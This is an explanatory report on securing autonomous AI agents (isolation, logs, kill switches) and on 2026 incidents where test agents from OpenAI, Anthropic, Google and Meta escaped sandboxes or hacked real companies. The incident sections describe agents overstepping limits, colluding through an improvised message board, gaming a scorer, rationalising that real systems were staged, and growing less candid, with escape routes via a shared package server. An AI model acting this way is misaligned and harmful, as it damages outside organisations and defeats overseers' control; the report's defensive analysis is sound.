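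Engineers commonly use two options between those extremes, though the NCSC may divide its scale differently. A container gives a program its own files and settings, but the program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. NVIDIA recommends keeping the sandbox's kernel separate from the host machine's. A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape its container, whereas a program in a virtual machine would normally also have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Stronger isolation generally requires more resources. Containers are light and start quickly, virtual machines need more memory, and dedicated hardware sits idle whenever the agent isn't running.

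A sandbox can also become more dangerous the longer it is used, because code, secrets and intellectual property can build up inside it. NVIDIA advises managing the sandbox's life cycle to prevent this. If the invoice agent's sandbox kept a copy of every invoice, it would hold 14,400 after a year, six times the number of records that narrow access was supposed to expose. The wholesaler could avoid this by deleting the sandbox every night and building a clean one in the morning.

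The NCSC also advises organisations to separate, where possible, the place where the agent runs, the systems that support it, and the inference service (the computers that run the model). The supporting systems might include the proxy that holds the keys and the log store. If they share a machine with the agent, someone who takes over that machine may get the keys and be able to erase the logs. The inference service may be handling work for other departments, and sharing a machine with the agent would put their data at risk too.

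This is slightly at odds with network level 4, where the model is inside the sandbox. The wholesaler could satisfy both recommendations by running the agent and the model on separate machines, connected to each other but to nothing outside.

Agents may find and exploit flaws in their own sandbox, a danger the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also raised on 11 August. The NCSC therefore recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. The layers should differ. Two nested containers may share a kernel and therefore a flaw, whereas an attacker who escapes a virtual machine would still need a different way past a separate firewall.

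### Logs and office hours

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to examine an agent's activity in near real time and afterwards. It recommends keeping the agent's transcripts and traces, along with the sandbox's records of access, proxy activity and network traffic. A transcript contains the text the model read and wrote, and a trace lists the agent's steps in order.

The transcript helps explain why an agent did something, but the sandbox's logs are better evidence of what it did. For example, the invoice agent's transcript might contain "I have checked the purchase order" when the access log shows no request for it. An investigator with only the transcript would probably believe the check had happened.

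The NCSC says the logs need protection and should be immutable where possible, meaning that nobody can alter them. One method is to send them to storage outside the sandbox, where the agent's account can add entries but cannot change or delete any. Without this, an attacker who took over the invoice agent could erase the record of what it had read, and the wholesaler might have to treat all 2,400 records as stolen. Permission to read the logs also needs to be restricted. Full transcripts contain the text of the invoices, so a log store open to the whole company would expose much of what the agent's narrow permissions were meant to protect.

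Agents' activity should go through the same security operations and incident response as human users' activity. If the wholesaler's security team gets an alarm when an employee downloads the customer database at midnight, it should also get one when an agent does.

Someone also has to be there to respond. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run their first experiments in office hours, when more people can watch, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Suppose a fault makes the invoice agent draft a duplicate payment every two minutes. If the fault starts at five o'clock on Friday afternoon and nobody notices until nine on Monday morning, the agent will have drafted 1,920 duplicates. If it starts on a Tuesday morning and someone notices within half an hour, staff will have at most 15 to delete.

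A quiet fortnight is weak evidence that the controls work, because perhaps nothing went wrong to test them. The wholesaler would learn more by sending the agent a harmless fake invoice with hidden instructions and timing how long anyone takes to react.

### Making an agent traceable by outsiders

An agent can also cause trouble for people who have never heard of the organisation running it. A fault might make the invoice agent request the same page from a small supplier's website thousands of times an hour. The supplier's engineer can see the IP address, a number that identifies where the requests come from, but it may lead only to a large cloud company that rents out computers. By the time the cloud company passes on a complaint, the website may have been down for a day.

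The NCSC therefore encourages organisations to make it easy for others to work out who is responsible for an agent's traffic. Turner reports two emerging methods. One is to use IP addresses that support reverse lookups, which turn an address back into a name. The engineer would look up the address, find a name that includes the wholesaler's web domain, and telephone the company. The other is to put identifying information in the agent's outgoing communications. Web requests already have a field for the name of the software making them, and the wholesaler could add a contact address there.

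These labels are reliable only if whoever runs the agent is honest. Anyone can write a false name in a web request, and the owner of an IP address can make a reverse lookup return a misleading one, so the engineer should check that the name also resolves to the same address. Labelling can also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because some websites block traffic that identifies itself as coming from an AI agent. Still, it takes little effort and helps with the most likely case, an agent that does harm by accident and whose owner would want to know.

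### Pulling the plug

The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to halt an agent's activity immediately. Stopping the agent's own program may not be enough. Many servers automatically restart a program that stops, and the agent may have started other agents or left a task running elsewhere. The NCSC therefore wants controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut off its communication with the model.

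Cutting the link to the model works because an agent needs a reply from the model before each new step. If the wholesaler closes that link, the invoice agent and any helpers that use the same link can make no further decisions. But they may already have started ordinary software that needs no model, such as a script that copies files to another server. Cutting the network stops that script from sending anything more.

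The right way to stop an agent depends on how the organisation has set it up. At network level 3, the agent's only outside connection is to the model service, so one firewall rule cuts off both the model and outside access. At level 4, the model runs inside the sandbox, so the agent will keep working without an external connection until someone stops the model or the machine.

The wholesaler should also disable the agent's account, in case someone has copied its credentials to a computer outside the firewall. Stopping an agent does not undo its work, so staff would need the logs to find out which of the day's 55 invoices it had finished. If the bank had already sent a payment, staff would have to ask for the money back.

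The switch must work without the agent's cooperation, because an agent may carry on after being told to stop, as Summer Yue's did. An organisation can test its switch by using it on an ordinary working day and checking whether the person on duty knows where it is and has permission to press it.

A business that buys an agent will depend on its supplier for much of this. Heaton, whose consultancy sells reviews of AI systems, suggests asking the supplier which network level the agent runs at, whose identity it uses, what it logs and how to turn it off. These are good questions, and even a customer without technical knowledge can notice when a supplier cannot answer them.

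### Behaviour after approval

The day after the August advice appeared, the security company Darktrace published a response, *AI Agents*, in which Cunningham (2026) argues that approving an agent is only the starting point. Organisations choose the agent's sandbox, credentials and approval steps before it starts work, based on how they expect it to behave, but its work then expands and it begins to use systems it has never touched before. An agent can also create a risk while working exactly as intended, for instance by opening sensitive information in a context nobody had foreseen. Cunningham concludes that organisations need to watch how agents behave and adjust the controls accordingly.

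Darktrace sells software that monitors behaviour, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound. The invoice agent has permission to read all 400 supplier records, but on a normal day it opens about 55, one for each invoice. If it opened all 400 in ten minutes, it would break no access rule. A permissions check wouldn't detect the problem, but monitoring that compared the agent's activity with an ordinary day's would.

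The argument is weak as a criticism of the NCSC, though, because the August advice recommends near-real-time monitoring, and the NCSC also tells organisations to reassess regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still appropriate. Cunningham acknowledges that the NCSC includes agents' activity in normal security operations, and says its general approach is broadly consistent with Darktrace's.

Behavioural monitoring has weaknesses of its own. A new agent has no history to compare its behaviour with, and a busy month-end may look like an attack. An alarm also comes only after the behaviour has started, and a program can copy 400 records in seconds. Monitoring is most useful for detecting behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit. Where the wholesaler can set a limit in advance, such as 30 supplier records an hour, the proxy should enforce it.

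### What August added to May

Much of the August advice is not new. In May the NCSC told organisations to limit agents' permissions and scope and to avoid long-lived credentials, as Greenberg reported in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also lists monitoring for unusual behaviour, threat modelling, and incident plans that cover loss of control. Many of these measures are older than AI agents. Haunted Lighthouse (2026), an analyst's website, notes that each of the five kinds of risk in the May guidance corresponds to a well-understood security failure, and Cunningham writes that most of the August controls will sound familiar to security teams.

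The clearest change since May is that the NCSC's advice of 20 August was mainly for organisations whose agents would have significant autonomy. The May guidance had told organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, and the Australian Signals Directorate had repeated much the same advice to individuals on 11 August. The NCSC did not withdraw the earlier warning, but it gave more help to organisations that had a reason to go beyond those limits. It also included a recommendation for particularly high-risk work.

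The August advice is also more specific than the earlier advice. An instruction such as "limit the agent's access" is hard to check, but a manager can find out in an afternoon whether an agent runs at network level 1 or level 2. The scales are less helpful for choosing a level. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default and disconnecting the agent entirely for the riskiest work, but otherwise leaves the choice to each organisation's threat modelling and tolerance for risk. That is defensible, because the same agent may be harmless in one company and dangerous in another, but a small business without a security team might have preferred a few worked examples.

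Unlike most of the others, the recommendation to make agents traceable by third parties mainly protects people outside the organisation, who had no say in whether to run the agent. It is an understandable addition after a summer in which agents under test had reached outsiders' systems.

News searches up to early December 2026 found no sign of the formal guidance the NCSC had promised. The agency had continued to publish on related subjects, including *One does not simply defend agentically* in September, on using agents in cyber defence, and an October post introducing a new AI chapter in its list of research problems. An organisation setting up an agent now should check the NCSC's website for the formal guidance and, if it isn't there, work from the August advice.

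## OpenAI's models and the break-in at Hugging Face

The largest of the incidents before the August advice took place between 8 and 13 July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, six days after the NCSC's post, so the public knew much less about the causes when the advice appeared than it did after the report.

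The test was ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data called a flag. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. About 5% ran on OpenAI's publicly sold GPT-5.6 Sol with its safety classifiers turned off. That estimate comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by the AI testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research.

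### The shared package server

In its technical report, OpenAI says that each agent worked in its own container, with separate rules for its network connections. OpenAI intended the agents to work independently of one another.

Their only intended link to the outside was the internal package server. It ran Artifactory, a product of the company JFrog, which downloaded packages from the internet when an agent requested them and kept copies.

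This is a reasonable way to supply packages, but every agent could reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could reach the internet. An agent could therefore send messages to the others if it could leave a file on the server, and could reach the internet if it could make the server fetch something other than a package. OpenAI had also given many of its research workloads the same credential for the server, whereas the NCSC later advised giving each agent its own identity. On the NCSC's scale of network restriction, the arrangement was closer to level 2, the allowlist, than to full disconnection.

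### Early signs in May and June

The first clear warning came on 8 May, during training on a spreadsheet task rather than a hacking test. The agent needed files on Google Drive but could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into Artifactory to get internet access. It failed, but it left a file on the server.

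Four days later, an agent on another training task needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It wrote a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The shared credential already let the agents write files, so they didn't have to hack anything. OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, but nothing on the server enforced this.

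By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. That same day, agents in another training workload, which had some permitted web access, used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials without authorisation to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in.

An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May and gave a warning. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board or of its significance.

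A second chance to intervene came a month later. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator powers over Artifactory. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing machines across the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

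The monitoring had worked by this point, but the staff then made the wrong decision. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have thought that probing a network was expected in a hacking test, which makes alerts of this kind hard to interpret. But each agent had an assigned target, and it was not Artifactory. A rule to stop the run after any activity beyond the target would have removed the need for judgement.

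The agents kept their access for another week, until they overloaded Artifactory and it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the known weak points and brought up a rebuilt server. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

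These were sensible repairs to the particular faults responders had found. However, every agent could still reach the new server, which was still connected to the internet, so one more unknown flaw would be enough to reopen the route. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Agents also rebuilt the message board on 8 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and according to METR about 1,200 of them used the board over the next few days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and credentials, divided up work and asked each other to wait while one agent finished a delicate step.

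On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent got around those controls by going through Artifactory.

Agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without requiring a login. They used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal's own platform was unharmed. In its late July updates, OpenAI said agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the incident.

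The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset there and posted them to the message board. The credentials still worked because nobody had cancelled them, so this step did not involve a failure of either company's defences.

Hugging Face's own controls failed the next day, a Saturday. The platform's machines, called workers, automatically process datasets that users upload, so they have to open files from strangers. Agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in this process, first to extract secrets from the workers and later to run commands on them. The secrets included credentials for other Hugging Face systems, which gave the agents a way into many other parts of the platform.

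According to OpenAI, agents went from running code on a single worker to administrative or machine-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers) in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had:

- run code on 41 production workers;
- gained full control of at least one production server;
- downloaded four private code repositories;
- obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

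An agent also altered one private code repository and submitted the change as a draft, but the change never reached the live platform.

The agents took much less customer data than this access would have allowed. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's investigation, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. The company was fortunate in what the agents were looking for, because a criminal with the same access could have distributed malicious code to a great many users.

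Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but luck may have helped here too. METR's reviewers found that a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, had stopped at about 01:30 the previous morning. The reviewers suspect some outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was.

### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to separate real security signals from routine noise. Its analysts first tried to reconstruct the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The analysts then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on their own machines.

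Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that it had responded too slowly to the first alerts over the weekend. When Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the case on 20 July, the company still did not know whose model was responsible.

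OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Willison (2026) notes this irony in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI's next warning came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Some ran on a different internal model and had found secret keys that earlier agents had left on the server. Those keys had remained there after the earlier runs were ended.

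Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours before that, agents took over a server, gained administrator access to a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its evidence. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July. The admission prompted Anthropic to review its past tests.

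OpenAI was slower to give details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the two companies' disclosures as of 29 July.

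Schneier on Security asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, its main anti-hacking law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The question is fair, but a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that OpenAI intended the access.

### Impossible tasks, persistence and the message board

OpenAI attributes the incident to persistent models, tasks that may have been impossible, and communication between agents that should have been working alone.

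ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is good evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck.

The models' failure to solve the tasks is weaker evidence that the tasks were impossible, since they may just be too hard for every model so far. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which is more than the 22% OpenAI's models had failed to solve. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however an agent had obtained it, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by finding the flag another way.

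With that scorer, the agents did not need to attack Hugging Face to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and that some agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag.

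Hugging Face inferred from the logs it recovered that the agents were trying to steal solutions, but METR's reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The reviewers' account is probably more accurate, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The longer OpenAI allowed an agent to reason, the more likely it was to join the message board. Training had encouraged this persistence, sometimes in bad ways. OpenAI's models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a score for each attempt makes successful behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to set a particular update time for a post on a mock social media site, though the site offered no way to do so. The agent discovered that it had excessive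 powers over its machine, used them to take full control, changed the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Communication probably developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an approved tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found their own channels, and the training rewarded that too.

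The agents' instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that they had gone beyond it. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another held back until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, but METR's reviewers looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that more than 90% joined in. In total, about 700 agents took part.

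OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. The scale was unusual, but OpenAI's report describes the same pattern two months earlier, when an agent attacked Artifactory over a missing spreadsheet source without being encouraged by posts on a message board. A missing file or an expired login can make an ordinary business task just as impossible.

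METR and Redwood Research make the strongest independent case for this account of the agents' behaviour, but their three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

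### OpenAI's test of its production set-up

OpenAI's commercial products have protections that the ExploitGym agents lacked. These include a system prompt (instructions the model receives before any task), the software that normally surrounds the model, safety classifiers and an automatic reviewer of risky actions.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production version of Codex, with its normal system prompt, could reduce this behaviour to less than 1% of its level in the same sort of model given the brief, generic instructions that OpenAI uses for research.

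The figure of less than 1% is relative to the baseline rate, not to the total number of runs. If agents attacked outside systems in 40 of every 100 runs at baseline, the production set-up would reduce that to fewer than 4 in every 1,000. OpenAI gives no baseline rate, so readers cannot calculate the actual rate with the production set-up.

Even so, a reduction of that size suggests that a model's instructions and surrounding software can greatly change how it behaves, and that a business using Codex should expect the conduct seen in July far less often. It also supports the NCSC's view that built-in safeguards are worth having as a baseline.

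The result cannot show that those safeguards would be enough on their own. OpenAI says the behaviour "can" fall this far, which may describe its best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the experiment does not separate their effects. OpenAI also does not say whether the agents in the new evaluation had a message board where other agents urged them on, which was a large part of what went wrong in July.

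The number of agents also matters. If the production set-up had cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to 1%, seven would have remained, and it took only one to find the 14 credentials and share them with the rest.

OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The company says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI was testing its defences on an attack it had already studied in detail.

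OpenAI had good reason to run a hacking test without classifiers, but less reason to run it without monitoring, because a developer can monitor an agent's reasoning without stopping it from attempting the task. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal programming agents this way, but it had not extended the monitoring to these evaluations, which had the fewest other safeguards.

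### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off the research environment's outside network access, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all use and training of the internal research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI based its longer-term changes to isolation on the assumption that some part of the system will fail. Risky workloads must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, one around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. OpenAI also prohibits these workloads from reaching the internet through another service, which is how the agents got out in July. Tasks that need web material can use a restricted store of saved pages. Because a safe configuration may become unsafe within a week, OpenAI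 is also using its own models to search for weaknesses.

The changes to incident response deal with the failures of late May and 27 June. OpenAI is drawing up rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, who has to respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. The behaviours to be escalated include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents.

OpenAI's monitors now examine the reasoning and actions of capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools. They should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If the responders can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to justify continuing the run, rather than just deciding, as they did,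 that stopping it was unnecessary.

An hour is still a long time, because in July the agents posted working credentials on their message board less than half an hour after first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face worker. OpenAI says it is developing a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert, and that it eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models, rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the cause most directly, but it will take time to find out whether a model trained this way gives up at the right moment or just gives up more often.

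The changes delayed OpenAI's training work. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research did not assess any of these measures, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded both the safeguards and the planned repairs.

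## Claude models that entered real companies' systems during tests

OpenAI's admission on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for cases where models had reached the internet when they should not have. The search began on Thursday 23 July. That same day, Anthropic found the first suspicious records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had found three incidents. On Monday it began notifying the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

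The incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers, built the environment for all six. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise set in a fictional scenario, with the flag on another machine.

Anthropic's prompt said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify where it could look for the flag. The machines actually had a live internet connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and says that neither company knew about it until the July review. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side expected something different. This is believable because, according to CyberScoop, Irregular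 argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. The two companies may have differed on whether an open connection was normal or even possible.

Claude therefore did not have to break out of anything, unlike OpenAI's agents. The models ran without safety classifiers, but Anthropic had left their safety training in place.

### A real company with a fictional company's name

The first incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, a model that Anthropic sells to the public. It had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat app. Irregular had given the company a name that matched a real website's domain.

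In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real company's website. The model noted in its written reasoning that the website was real and had real users. It then downloaded the users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

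Three other runs of the exercise went much the same way. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this incident the most serious of the three in impact, because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

### A malicious package on a public registry

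The second incident was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, found a document telling the fictional company's new programmers to install a software package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package of that name existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the fictional company to install it.

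The model spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, and the phone number cost money. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for online payment services. When none of this worked, it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

The package was available for less than an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anyone could have installed it, but Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that test new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

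Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the systems were staged, because they showed a date in 2026 and it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the identity of the websites it visited, though those organisations were genuine. When the security scanners began installing its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

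### The model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the machine and ended up on the internet.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model ran a series of tests to find out whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors, and broke into one company's application. Later it saw a real company's name, decided that the system had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without anyone telling it to.

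### A fourth case from January

The July search missed an incident. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model gave its target machine a network address that another machine was already using, which cut off the target and made the task impossible. After identifying the problem, the model used the command for abandoning the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's own test software. It tried to abandon the task seven more times. Between these attempts, it reached a third party's machine, took administrator control with a password it found in a file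 there, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is fairly reassuring, though an AI model did most of the checking, as in July.

### Irregular's other customers

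The same fault affected other developers. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the Muse Spark model had exploited a security vulnerability. OpenAI acknowledged a similar case. On 18 September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Sabin, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one, and entered the other two with credentials it found in a public repository. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported Google's statement that the model stopped once it determined the companies were real, that it did no damage and that the behaviour was not misalignment.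 Irregular had notified the developers in late July, but Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching company name to "human oversight". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that security specialists were unimpressed. Irregular never said how many incidents there had been, and argued that cases arising from one test scenario were not really separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because each company whose systems Claude or Gemini entered has its own damage to assess.

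Woodward also objected that Irregular's plan to keep rechecking its test environments would directly help only if the real domain had become relevant after the test was designed. This seems a little harsh, because a second check can also catch what the first one missed. Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

Similar accidents happened repeatedly at one contractor, but Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) did not accept that blaming the contractor was enough. In a letter about the Meta case, it called "misconfigurations" unacceptable when so much was at stake and asked for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure.

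### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic described what had happened as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and an alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Anthropic argued that the models had been doing what the exercise asked, under a false belief that its own prompt had given them. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that had stopped.

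A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as an operational failure and as evidence of two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The assessment of 9 September confirmed both. In it, Anthropic also said that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, given that they relied on what Claude had written.

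Experiments on the records of the first three incidents account for much of the change. Researchers cut a record off at a chosen point, altered something in the text, and had the model continue from there many times. They counted how often it still took the harmful step. When a re-run lasted several steps, another Claude model simulated the outside systems, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers also stopped partway through the records to ask the model questions.

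### Mythos 5 and the evidence it ignored

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the responses probably came from real systems, so the model could recognise the evidence. But during the incident, when it had a task to finish, it clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

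Next, the researchers re-ran the model from the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went beyond its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs with or without the new evidence.

This result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had been acting on a false belief, weakening that belief should have made it more careful. Only a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of re-runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

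The model also became less candid as it went on. Soon after choosing its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero, although the model had gathered far more evidence. When the researchers told it that its answer was a private note, it admitted possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%.

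Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words, and found weak signs of doubts that the model never wrote down. The tools' output can include made-up details, so the behavioural results are better evidence.

### A lucky stop, and a question of permission

Anthropic had published the internal research model's decision to back off after recognising the real company as a hopeful sign, but that outcome was rare. Researchers re-ran the model's record from the point of recognition, allowing up to ten further actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs. It might have stopped later, since a small chance at each step adds up over a long run, but only if each decision is fairly independent of the last.

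This is a reason to be wary of Google's conclusion about Gemini, which also stopped. A model that stops once may have good judgement or may have been lucky, and a single record isn't enough to tell which.

The internal model backed off every time the researchers began its reasoning with a sentence saying that the situation was real. It also admitted its mistakes more readily than Mythos 5. When asked whether it had treated the evidence unfairly, it agreed at least partly in every answer that it had.

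Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the company as real in 89% of its answers and claimed in 75% that it had permission to be there. It reasoned that the company's website was reachable from the exercise and had the right name, so the organisers must have arranged it. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

The re-runs fit this account. With the record unchanged, the model continued to engage with the real company's system in about 69% of them. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading pages rather than changing or attacking anything. A firm note from the user that access was prohibited reduced it to zero.

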